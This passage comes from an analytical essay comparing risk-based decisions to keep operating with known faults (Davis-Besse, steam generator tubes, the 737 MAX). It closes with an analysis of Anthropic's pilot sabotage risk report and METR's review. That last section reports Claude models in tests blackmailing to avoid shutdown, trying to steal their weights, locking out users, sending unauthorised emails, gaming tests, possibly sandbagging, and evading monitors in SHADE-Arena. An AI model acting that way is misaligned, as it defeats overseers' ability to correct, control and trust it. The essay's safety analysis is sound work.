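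Adding the three separate figures still gives about 6 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the combined result. The combination is so much worse because a damaged head makes a break more likely, while a blocked sump makes the break harder to survive. The largest contribution came from a large break, to which the NRC gave a probability of about 0.026 over the year. It put the chance that the sump failed at 0.2, and the chance that the pumps could not cope with a failed sump at 0.8:

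0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³.

For a fairer comparison, the table scales each yearly figure to the 47 days of the delay.

| Later estimate | For one year | For 47 days | Compared with the original 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozzle ejection only | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 times |
| Damaged head, emergency systems normal | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times |
| Head, sump and pumps together | 6 × 10⁻³ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 110 times |

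The second row is the fairest test of the estimate as a reason to postpone the inspection, because the managers needed to know how dangerous it was to leave the head unexamined. By that test, the estimate was too low by a factor of roughly 10. The range for the head alone gives factors of 7 to 37. The true factor may be higher, because scaling by time assumes a constant risk and the cavity was probably growing.

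The third row is closer to the plant's actual danger, but it would be harsh to blame the crack analysts for the difference, because the debris problem was separate from the cracks and a nozzle inspection would not have revealed it. Still, the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 2.7 × 10⁻³ was much too low for the plant's actual condition. In the 2005 analysis, the two leading accident sequences after a medium-sized break imply a CCDP of about 0.08, or one core damage accident in 13 breaks instead of one in 370.

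These later figures are also model results. The NRC asked experts to judge how large the cavity had been a year earlier, then simulated how it might have grown. It acknowledged that different experts might have given different answers. It did no formal uncertainty analysis but tested many alternative assumptions, and most of the plausible combinations gave results between 2 × 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻².

### How close the lining came to failing

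Whether the cavity caused an accident depended on the thin steel lining at its bottom. *Update on Structural Integrity Assessment of Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head* (Thadani, 2004) explains why the NRC had to revise its first strength calculations. Those calculations assumed, based on a few earlier tests on thin plates, that the lining would hold until the pressure overcame the strength of the metal.

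Oak Ridge National Laboratory then took discs of similar lining from the vessel of a cancelled plant and pressurized them until they burst. Some discs were intact and others had cracks cut into them. *Experimental Program for Investigating the Influence of Cladding Defects on Burst Pressure*, which covers 13 tests, reports that a strength model adequately predicted when the intact discs would fail. The cracked discs failed when the crack tore through the metal. The lining at Davis-Besse was cracked, so the first model had left out the way the lining was most likely to fail.

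The new estimate depended on how the analysts described the cracks. The cracks formed a branching network about 2 inches long and up to 0.1 inches deep. Normal operating pressure was 2,165 pounds per square inch (psi).

| How analysts represented the cracks | Median failure pressure | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One crack 2 inches long and 0.1 inches deep | 3,000 psi | 2,700 to 3,300 psi |
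| One crack 0.66 inches long and 0.065 inches deep | 5,250 psi | 3,900 to 6,550 psi |

The NRC preferred the longer crack, which follows the engineering code's method for treating several cracks as one. On that basis, the lining could withstand 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pressure, or 1.1 to 1.3 times the 2,500 psi at which the safety valves open. Examination of the real lining supports the view that it was not about to burst. The cracks would have had to tear before the lining failed, and they showed no sign of tearing at operating pressure.

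Thadani estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months, with a median of 5. Five months later, Kirk (2004), in *Reports Detailing Structural Analysis of Corrosion Wastage at Davis Besse*, gave a range of 2 to 22 months. Both stressed that nobody knew how fast the cavity or the cracks were growing. If workers had missed the cavity in March 2002 and the plant had kept running, the lining would probably have failed before the next refuelling shutdown, about two years later.

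The precursor analysis gave about a 20 per cent chance that the head would have failed during the year before the shutdown, so it was more likely to hold than to fail. This is compatible with the finding that failure was not imminent in February 2002, because the strength calculations describe the cavity that workers found, whereas the precursor analysis includes larger cavities that could have developed from what the experts thought was there a year earlier.

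### What precursors reveal about risk models

The NRC has analysed precursors since 1979. Its analysts take an actual fault or event, enter it in the plant's risk model, and calculate the probability of core damage from that point. They then subtract the plant's normal risk for the same period. For Davis-Besse, the probability was 6.2 × 10⁻³ with the faults and 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ without them.

This gives analysts far more events to learn from than accidents do. In 2004, the NRC counted 18 "significant" precursors since 1979, meaning events with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. Four were worse than the 2002 discovery at Davis-Besse:

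- the Three Mile Island accident in 1979;
- damage to a heat exchanger at Brunswick in 1981;
- a loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse itself in 1985;
- an unavailable high-pressure injection pump at Shearon Harris in 1991.

One aim of the programme is to check whether real events follow the accident sequences that rank as most important in risk models. The check is only partial, because the analysts calculate the remaining risk with the same kind of model. An error in how the model represents the emergency systems will also affect the precursor result.

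The probability of a blocked sump is an example. A major reactor safety study in 1975 put it at 1 × 10⁻⁶, with little explanation, and found that changing it by a factor of 100 made no difference. NRC models later used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for every pressurised water reactor. Research published in 2002 put the probability after a large break at 0.4 to 0.9 for most plants. The 1975 test was reassuring only because it didn't try values anywhere near that high.

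For Davis-Besse with an undamaged head, correcting the sump figure raised the total core damage frequency (CDF) by only about 10 per cent. An input can be wrong by a factor of thousands without changing the total much until something else in the plant deteriorates. So a model that has worked well for an undamaged plant may be badly wrong for a damaged one.

### Counting accidents

Another check is to count how often reactors have melted down. The table compares the accident record with what we would expect if every reactor had a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, close to the usual estimate for Davis-Besse. It uses rough figures of 2,500 reactor-years for the United States between 1979 and 2004 and 20,000 for the world to date.

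| What is counted | Core damage accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States from 1979 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% |
| United States from 1980 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| World, by site | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |
| World, by reactor | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4% |

The three sites are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. Starting the American count a year later removes its only accident. Counting the Fukushima reactors separately makes the computed frequency look almost impossible, but the 0.4 per cent is valid only if the accidents were independent, and a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns.

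People who think the computed figures are sound can argue for a narrower reference class (the set of reactors and accidents counted as comparable). Chernobyl had a very different design, operators changed their plants after Three Mile Island, and the usual estimate for Davis-Besse excludes external events such as tsunamis. Each exclusion is reasonable on its own. But if analysts drop every accident whose cause they now understand, they will always be left with a clean record. They will also have dropped the accidents that surprised people, which are the best evidence of what the models leave out.

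The worldwide count by site seems the least bad of the four. It suggests that 5 × 10⁻⁵ may be too low by a factor of about 3, but three accidents are too few to rule that figure out. The count also can't show whether an estimate for one damaged plant is sound.

### A good outcome and a good decision

Long kept his criticism of the NRC's process separate from any claim that the decision was wrong. Meserve was less consistent, because he counted later discoveries in the staff's favour but not against them. He objected to "Monday-morning quarterbacking" by critics who brought up the corrosion, which the staff had not known about, yet he used the results of the same inspection to show that the staff's judgement about the cracks had been correct.

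The fairer test is whether the decision was reasonable given the information the managers had or could easily have obtained. The later estimates are useful only for showing how large the stakes were. Scaled to 47 days, the 20 per cent chance of the head failing becomes about 2.6 per cent. With the mostly invented costs used earlier, waiting has an expected cost of about $33 million, compared with $15 million for inspecting early. The difference could be smaller, because most of the breaks in the NRC's simulation were small and might have cost less. On these figures, delaying the inspection was probably a bad decision, even though it turned out well.

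In November 2001 the managers could not have known the figure of 2.6 per cent, so it doesn't prove they were careless. The stronger criticism is that they did not ask the resident inspector what he had seen, and that they left a known form of corrosion out of the estimate. Those would have been mistakes even if the head had turned out to be sound.

A plant's survival is weak evidence that the decision to keep it running was sound, as FirstEnergy's original request shows. The company wanted to run until 31 March, six weeks after the actual shutdown. The NRC's lowest estimate of how much longer the lining would have lasted was two months, so the plant would probably have survived that delay as well. Yet the added risk, calculated by the NRC's own method, would have exceeded the agency's guideline.

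## Comparing cases where a risk estimate supported continued operation

Lessons from Davis-Besse alone might not apply elsewhere. Other operators and regulators have also known about a fault, calculated a probability and let operation continue. Two of these cases are especially well documented. American reactors ran with cracked steam generator tubes from the 1990s, and the decision to keep them running proved sound. The Boeing 737 MAX was allowed to keep flying after its first crash, and a second crash followed within months.

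### Leaving cracked tubes in service

In a steam generator, reactor coolant flows through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils the water outside them. According to NRC's *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria*, a March 2001 review, the tubes make up more than half the surface of the pressure boundary. The containment building serves as a backup for other parts of the boundary, but coolant from a ruptured tube can bypass it through the steam pipes. The review lists eleven tube ruptures worldwide between 1975 and 2000.

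Operators originally had to repair or plug any tube that had lost more than 40 per cent of its wall thickness. That rule suited tubes that wore thin evenly, but by the 1990s the main problem was narrow, branching cracks. Operators look for these with an eddy-current probe, which sets up small electric currents in the metal and measures how flaws disturb them. The probe finds most cracks deeper than about 20 per cent of the wall, but it can't reliably show whether a crack has passed 40 per cent. Under the old rule, operators would have had to plug every tube with a doubtful signal.

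In August 1995 the NRC let plant operators judge tubes by signal strength instead of crack depth. A ¾-inch tube could stay in service if its signal was below 1 volt, and a ⅞-inch tube if its signal was below 2 volts. The NRC acknowledged that some tubes with objectionably deep cracks would probably stay in service.

The NRC limited the new criteria to certain Westinghouse steam generators and to one kind of crack, which starts on the outside of a tube where the tube passes through a support plate. It also required an enhanced inspection of the tubes. The operator had to use the results to estimate how much the tubes would leak in an accident and to predict their condition over the next operating cycle.

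Operators could also monitor the tubes for leaks while the reactor was running. NRC's *Issue 163* gives a typical leakage limit of 150 gallons a day, above which the operator must promptly shut down. This is about 0.1 gallons per minute, a tenth of the limit on unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse.

### Hopenfeld's dissent

Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the NRC, had objected to this approach since December 1991, after widespread tube cracking at the Trojan plant in Oregon. He worried that a break in the main steam line, the large pipe that carries steam to the turbines, would suddenly lower the pressure outside the tubes, and cracked tubes could leak badly. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1994), he was concerned that the leakage might exceed what the emergency water tank could replace, and the core could be damaged. He also saw no direct relation between a crack's voltage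 and how much it would leak.

NRC staff estimated that steam line breaks would cause coolant to bypass the containment 7 × 10⁻⁷ times per reactor per year. Hopenfeld estimated 1 × 10⁻⁴, about 140 times as high. They differed mainly on whether the operators would cool and depressurise the reactor and cut back the emergency pumps before the pumps' water tank ran dry. The staff put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000. Hopenfeld thought the operators would almost certainly fail, because the break would damage many tubes at once and leave too little time.

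A subcommittee of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards conducted the review and collected estimates of how the operators' chances of success depend on the number of ruptured tubes.

| Tubes ruptured | Time available | Time needed | Chance that operators fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 to 13.1 hours | 2.9 hours | 0.001 to 0.19 |
| 10 | 3.5 hours, if operators cut back the pumps after one hour | – | 0.003 to 0.02 |
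| 15 | 66 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.2 |

The rows don't form a smooth series, probably because the analysts made different assumptions about what operators would have to do. But the staff's 1 in 1,000 is at the favourable end even for a single tube. If the staff's result is proportional to the chance of operator error, a chance of 0.2 would raise it to

7 × 10⁻⁷ × (0.2 ÷ 0.001) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year,

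which is slightly higher than Hopenfeld's figure. So the two sides could have agreed about how well operators perform under a given time pressure and still have been two orders of magnitude apart. What they needed to know was how often a steam line break would rupture fifteen tubes instead of one. If it did so one time in ten, the staff's figure would rise to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Nobody had the data to answer this. No main steam line had ever broken at an operating reactor, though at least two similar depressurisations had occurred during testing before start-up. An NRC engineer who had experienced one such event described sonic booms and violent shaking to the subcommittee, and said that people in the control room might have trouble even talking to each other.

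The subcommittee agreed with Hopenfeld that the staff had no technically defensible account of what this shaking would do to the tubes. It rejected some of his other arguments, such as that a jet from one cracked tube would cut through its neighbours. It wanted future risk analyses to include multiple ruptures and the higher operator failure rates that go with them.

The subcommittee still concluded that the repair criteria adequately protected the public, and considered the 1-volt and 2-volt thresholds conservative. Powers reported in *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity* that the full committee endorsed the subcommittee's conclusions.

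These findings are compatible because the case for leaving the tubes in service rested mainly on inspections and limits. The operator had examined the tubes, left only small flaws in them, and would examine them again after one cycle. A violent steam line break was also a danger under any repair rule. But both sides agreed that leaving cracked tubes in place made larger leaks more likely, and the subcommittee could not determine how much risk this added. It judged the criteria safe enough as an interim measure and urged the staff to resolve the question quickly.

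### How well the tube decision held up

Only one rupture in the review's list came after August 1995, and it involved a different kind of crack in a different part of the tube. Three earlier ruptures had come from cracks that started on the outside of the tube, so such cracks were a real danger. Five and a half years is a fairly short record, but it covers many plants, and operators inspected the tubes repeatedly.

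This is evidence that the repair criteria worked. It is only weak evidence about the staff's estimate of 7 × 10⁻⁷, because that estimate was for an accident that had never happened.

Resolving the dissent took far longer than it should have. In December 1999, eight years after he first raised his concerns, Hopenfeld told the NRC's chief staff official in *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity Issues* (1999) that none had been resolved to his satisfaction. The independent review ended in February 2001. The NRC closed its main file on the issue in July 2007, and by the end of September every pressurised water reactor in the country had new licence conditions for its tubes.

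Those conditions fixed a weakness in the old rules, which let an operator plug a badly cracked tube without checking how close it had come to bursting. According to the NRC, operators must now check at each inspection whether all the tubes have stayed strong enough since the last one. Each tube must be able to withstand three times the normal pressure difference across its wall and 1.4 times the difference expected in a design-basis accident. Operators must also plan their inspections so that the tubes will stay strong enough until the next one.

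The checks matter because operators based their predictions on steady crack growth, which could be wrong. Cracks of this kind can grow slowly until they join up and then grow quite fast. The subcommittee recommended that the NRC compare predicted flaw growth with what inspectors later found and look for systematic errors. With similar records for vessel head nozzles, the NRC could have judged in 2001 how far to trust its crack model.

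### An inspection that missed the crack

The only rupture after 1995 was at Indian Point 2, north of New York City. On 15 February 2000, a tube failed while the reactor was at full power, leaking about 150 gallons a minute. The crack had started on the inside of the tube, in the bend at the top, so the voltage criteria did not apply to it.

The case doesn't meet the test because no probability was on record beforehand. Consolidated Edison, the operator, had inspected the tubes in 1997 and missed the crack, so it wasn't justifying continued operation despite a known risk. The case is still useful because it shows that a tube can pass inspection and still be cracked.

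In its letter to the company, the NRC listed several warnings from the 1997 inspection: a crack of the same kind, signs that some tubes had been dented, and substantial interference in the probe's signal. Interference can hide a real crack, so it makes a clean result less reassuring. The rupture did not harm the public, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC's staff concluded that leaving the damaged tube in service had significantly reduced the plant's safety margin and made a rupture more likely.

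An analyst who counts an inspection as reducing risk needs to know what kind of damage it could have found in the conditions at the time. FirstEnergy's assumption that inspectors would miss only 5 per cent of leaks at Davis-Besse did not adequately account for those conditions.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. In response, flight control software called MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots tried to counteract it. Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS.

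Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. The agency told pilots to respond to these symptoms with an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. It then estimated how dangerous the aircraft would be with the directive in force but the software unchanged.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes an FAA estimate dated 3 December 2018. The FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. It expected Boeing to have a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

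A crash every two years sounds intolerable, but most of that risk was in the future, when there would be many more aircraft. The estimate works out at

15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ fatal crashes per aircraft per year.

There were 387 aircraft in service by March 2019. If that many had flown from 3 December until the end of July, the expected number of crashes would have been

387 × 240/365 × 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.026,

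or about a 1 in 40 chance of losing an airliner. The true figure implied by the FAA's estimate was probably somewhat higher, because the fleet would take years to reach 4,800, so the expected crashes would be spread over fewer flights.

This conversion is fair for the same reason that the NRC was right to count only the weeks in question at Davis-Besse. But a 1 in 40 chance of killing everyone on an aircraft is high for a fault that was already known. That figure also depends on the assumption that 1 in 100 pilots would have failed. If 1 in 10 would have failed, and the risk is proportional to the pilots' failure rate, the chance of a crash before the fix rises to roughly 1 in 4.

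There was already some evidence against the lower figure. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. The FAA did know that two Lion Air crews had encountered the fault. The crew that flew the aircraft the day before the crash reportedly recovered, but the next crew did not.

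Two cases with one failure are a tiny sample. Even so, if an analyst had given the 1 in 100 assumption as much weight as 100 earlier cases, adding these two would raise the estimated failure rate to 2 in 102, nearly double. Neither Lion Air crew had seen the directive, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, though how much better depended on the directive.

The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not clearly identify the fault. The cues pilots would see also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS three days after the directive, but pilots still had to recognise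 the fault in time.

The FAA gave different accounts of how it used the estimate. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that the agency said the estimate had validated its decision to issue the directive. Aerospace America reports that the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, defended the decision not to ground the fleet immediately by telling Congress that the cause of the first crash was not yet known. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known that a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and had already decided to require a design change.

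On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA's estimate implied about a 1 per cent chance of a crash by that date. The agency could have been very unlucky, but the crash is strong evidence that its estimate was too low. Someone who had seen a 10 per cent chance that the true rate was ten times the FAA's estimate should have raised that to just over half after the crash. A second risk assessment led the FAA to ground the aircraft.

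The House committee could not establish which senior FAA leaders had known about the December estimate. The head of aviation safety said he was unfamiliar with the details. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a later review by the National Academies of Sciences, which made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method. The FAA declined to discuss the December estimate with the reviewers.

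### What separates the cases

The table adds Davis-Besse and the NRC's 2021–22 review of high-energy arcing faults. It leaves out Indian Point 2, where the argument did not use a probability.

| Case | Fault | Estimate and its main basis | Inspection of the plant or aircraft | What would end operation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2001–02 | Suspected nozzle cracks | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ chance of core damage in seven weeks, from leaks at other plants and a crack model | Incomplete, with poor records | The agreed date | No accident, but a deep cavity in the vessel head |
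| Steam generator tubes, from 1995 | Known small cracks | 7 × 10⁻⁷ containment bypasses per year after a steam line break, assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of operator error | Required, with a repeat after each cycle | A leakage limit, or poor results at the next inspection | No rupture from these cracks by early 2001 |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Known software fault in every aircraft | 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life, assuming that 1 pilot in 100 fails | Fault known, but little evidence on how pilots would respond | A software fix due by July 2019 | Second crash, 157 deaths |
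| Arcing faults, 2021–22 | Damage could spread further than models assumed | 5 × 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents per reactor-year, from six faults in 1,200 reactor-years | Visits to two volunteer plants | A finding that the NRC needed to act at once | No new requirements |

The size of the risk estimate does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. The estimates cover different kinds of accident over different periods, so ranking them would mean little. The estimate for Davis-Besse was very small, even though its vessel head was badly damaged. The estimate for the steam generator tubes was smaller still. The experts who reviewed it did not trust it, but the decision to keep running was sound without it.

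A clearer pattern is that the risk estimates depended heavily on people responding correctly in an emergency. At Davis-Besse, operator error made up 40 per cent of the laboratory's conditional core damage probability. Hopenfeld and the NRC's staff disagreed by a factor of about 1,000 on the chance that operators would fail, and the FAA's estimate depended on the 1 in 100 figure for pilots. In all three cases, the accident itself could have made the task harder by distracting or confusing people or leaving them less time. A reviewer should ask whether the human error figure came from people facing the same emergency, and should recalculate the result with a figure ten times as high.

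The temporary measures had a similar weakness. FirstEnergy promised to have an operator start emergency cooling, and the FAA told pilots which procedure to use. Each measure would reduce the risk only if someone recognised the problem and acted in time. A limit on tube leakage is easier to rely on, because the operator can act on a measurement before an accident begins.

The tube decision also had the best evidence about the actual equipment and the clearest reasons to stop. At Davis-Besse, the cracks could grow unobserved until the agreed date. The FAA already knew that every 737 MAX had the same software, so inspecting more aircraft would not have shown whether pilots could recover. The equivalent of an inspection would have been to put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, without warning them, and see how many recovered. That could have been done in weeks and would have tested the assumption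 the whole estimate depended on.

This comparison supports giving an estimate more weight when someone has examined the part of it most likely to be wrong, and when operation would end early if a measurable sign of trouble appeared. The conclusion is tentative because only one of the four cases clearly has both features. Indian Point 2 shows that an operator can appear to have both and still miss the damage.

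Staff objected both at Davis-Besse and over the steam generator tubes, so the cases differ less in whether there was dissent than in what happened next. Outside experts eventually examined Hopenfeld's arguments about the tubes one at a time and accepted some of them, whereas the three dissenters at Davis-Besse took part in a show of hands and did not file a formal objection.

### Failures get investigated

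These cases are not a random sample. GAO examined the Davis-Besse decision because workers had found a cavity, and Congress examined the FAA's estimate because a second aircraft had crashed. The low computed chance that a reactor would fail to shut down is remembered partly because of the trouble at Salem 1 in 1983. The tube decision is well documented largely because Hopenfeld kept objecting for almost a decade. People outside the agency may have little reason to read the file on a deferral that goes smoothly and draws no objections.

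This somewhat strengthens the point NRC officials made to GAO, that the agency used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. If so, one bad decision is little evidence of how often the process fails. Even three bad decisions in a decade would be only 3 out of about 15,000.

But nobody knows how many of the other decisions were sound. Accidents are so rare that an absence of them proves very little. Suppose, for illustration, that all 1,500 decisions each year carried the same calculated risk as the delay at Davis-Besse. The expected number of core damage accidents would be

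1,500 × 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.01 per year,

or about one a century. If every estimate were too low by a factor of 10, there would be about one a decade, and the chance of getting through a given decade without any would still be 35 per cent. Most licensing decisions involve far less risk than this, so the real record is even less informative. The NRC could have been making the same mistake for years without an accident to reveal it.

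Selection also makes it hard to tell which features of a bad decision caused the trouble. For example, the poor records of the Davis-Besse decision are evidence that poor records lead to poor decisions only if the records of uneventful decisions are better.

A fairer test would take a random sample of past deferrals, chosen without regard to outcome, and compare the estimate made before each one with the damage inspectors later found. If 100 such cases contained no serious surprise, a reviewer could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of such surprises was below 3 per cent. This would be much stronger evidence than thousands of decisions without an accident, because inspectors can find that an estimate was wrong even when nothing has failed.

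The plants where NRC officials said they had allowed much higher risks would be a good place to begin, since the estimates for those plants would have had the least room for error. The steam generator programme already collects suitable records. Within 180 days of each inspection, operators must report what they found, how many tubes they plugged, and whether the tubes had kept their required strength. This applies even when the results are unremarkable, so the records include successes as well as failures.

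## How AI developers justify deploying models with observed anomalies

The operators and regulators in the earlier cases all put a number on the danger of continuing to operate, however doubtful the number was. AI developers make a similar decision several times a year, but they usually describe the danger only in words. They test a new model, find that it sometimes deceives people or does things it has no permission to do, and publish a document explaining why they are releasing it anyway.

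Behaviour like this is an observed anomaly, a departure from what the developer intended. Some anomalies appear only in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. Others appear in ordinary work. NDTV reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and, during internal trials, aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which are digital keys to other systems.

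Anthropic publishes two kinds of document about anomalous behaviour in its models. A system card accompanies each new model and describes how it behaved in tests. A risk report covers all the company's models at a given date and argues that their combined risk is acceptable.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a given harm, that it is unlikely to try, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls these inability, alignment and control arguments. The first two are like estimates of how often a reactor pipe breaks, and the third is like relying on the emergency pumps when one does.

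### The 2025 pilot report

These arguments are modeled on a report on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic finished in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) states that the report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Anthropic produced it for practice, as its policy did not require such a report for Opus 4, which was already in use.

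Anthropic limited the report to "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes misuse by people and lesser faults such as flattering users. The events it covers could lead to a catastrophe but are not catastrophes themselves. For example, a model that corrupted Anthropic's safety research would cause no immediate deaths, but it might lead the company to trust a dangerous model later. Such an event plays the same role in the argument as an initiating event does in a PRA.

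### What Opus 4 did in tests

Anthropic examined the model's tendencies with more than a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction. It disclosed several anomalies:

- In extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who were about to shut it down, or to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.
- When instructions told it to take initiative and it came across serious wrongdoing by its simulated users, it frequently locked them out of their systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police.
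- It sometimes wrote code that passed a particular test without solving the problem.
- An early version occasionally took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because Anthropic had trained it on published transcripts of research into such behaviour.

Anthropic tolerated the blackmail and attempted theft because they were rare in the finished model and hard to provoke, and because Opus 4 nearly always described what it was doing and made no attempt to hide it. The company concluded that the unusual situations had produced this behaviour, and that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. It added that Opus 4 might still do something clearly wrong in rare, isolated cases.

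This reasoning works only if the tests would have exposed a hidden goal. Anthropic had tried its methods on two models in which researchers had planted bad behaviour, and the methods caught it both times. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Under the rule of succession, used earlier for the Davis-Besse nozzles, two successes in two trials imply a 3 in 4 chance of success in the next. Planted behaviour may also be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself.

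Another worry is that a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. In about 5 per cent of conversations in one automated audit, Opus 4 wrote text showing clear awareness that it was being tested. Its behaviour changed little in those conversations. Anthropic found this only slightly reassuring, because it was not sure what a model faking good behaviour would do differently.

### Whether it could do harm unnoticed

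The inability argument was that Opus 4 often made obvious errors in tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it was bad at hiding what it was doing in complex tasks.

The evidence for the second part included SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easier to catch than an earlier Claude model. Anthropic admitted that a better-prepared version might have done noticeably better.

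Opus 4 could in principle have been deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic thought this very unlikely because it had trained the model hard for reliability, and the model's limitations fit a gradual trend across earlier models. If Opus 4 had been sandbagging, models would have had to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and able to fake unreliability.

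Opus 4's written reasoning was less trustworthy than it might have been, because Anthropic's training had probably given the model some incentive to leave harmful information out of it. Anthropic discovered internal misunderstandings about this only when outside reviewers asked.

### Nine routes and their safeguards

Anthropic then described nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For each route, it estimated how many harmful actions the model would need to take and how difficult they would be, and graded each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. Four of the nine routes show how the grades vary.

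| Route | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from its tendencies | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many simple actions | Strong | Weak |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | A few difficult actions | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying itself to an outside computer and running there | A few difficult actions | Moderate | Strong |
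| Leaking confidential information | A few simple actions | Moderate | Weak |

The number of actions matters because a developer needs to catch only a few before it restricts or withdraws the model. Suppose monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt. The chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 88 per cent for twenty attempts but only 10 per cent for one. Mediocre monitoring can therefore be enough against a plan that needs many steps. As with the repeated inspections at Davis-Besse, this assumes independence: if every attempt falls into the same blind spot, twenty are no easier to catch than one.

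Leaks are the hardest case because one simple action could be enough. Anthropic ran Opus 4 ten times in each of eleven scenarios where it came across evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer, and the model never leaked anything. If the 110 runs were independent, a leak rate above about 2.7 per cent would be unlikely. But if the ten runs of each scenario always came out the same way, there were only eleven trials, and the rate could be as high as 24 per cent. Anthropic called leaks the least well-controlled route and the most likely to cause a significant incident, but accepted the risk because a leak is far from a catastrophe.

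### A verdict in words

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability, explaining that its staff did not understand the routes well enough to agree on one.

Anthropic's choice not to give a number is defensible, given how inaccurate the estimate at Davis-Besse proved to be. An invented figure of one in 100,000 would have looked more exact without being better founded. But a regulator could multiply the NRC's estimate by the length of the delay, compare the result with a limit and later discover that the estimate was too low by a factor of about ten, none of which is possible with "very low". The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies they assessed below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

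Anthropic's pilot report was also better than anything the NRC wrote in 2001 because it listed the conditions that would put its conclusion in doubt without further investigation. They included a new method that halved the model's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests, and the use of a new model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. Opus 4.1, a small update, triggered none of these conditions, but the report did not apply to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also released by then, because they triggered at least one.

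### METR's review

Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review the argument before publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted text, sent written questions to the company and interviewed key employees. They also asked whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower. They agreed that the risk was very low and that Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions.

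METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had shown that Opus 4 revealed what it was doing in complex tasks, but a model might act on a simple bad motive without writing out any reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of this "instinctual" reasoning without the tests revealing it, which made its reviewers slightly less confident in the conclusion. They still thought such hidden reasoning was unlikely, because of the model's limited abilities and their experience with earlier models.

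METR also rejected some of the supporting arguments, including Anthropic's suggestion that a model would gain little by feigning incompetence because people would then give it less access. METR replied that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, might benefit from hiding its abilities until it had a better opportunity to use them.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its argument between drafts. GAO's consultants, by comparison, saw the Davis-Besse calculation only after the cavity had made it notorious. METR still relied largely on Anthropic's own evidence, much as the NRC had relied on FirstEnergy's crack growth rates.

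### Claude Opus 5

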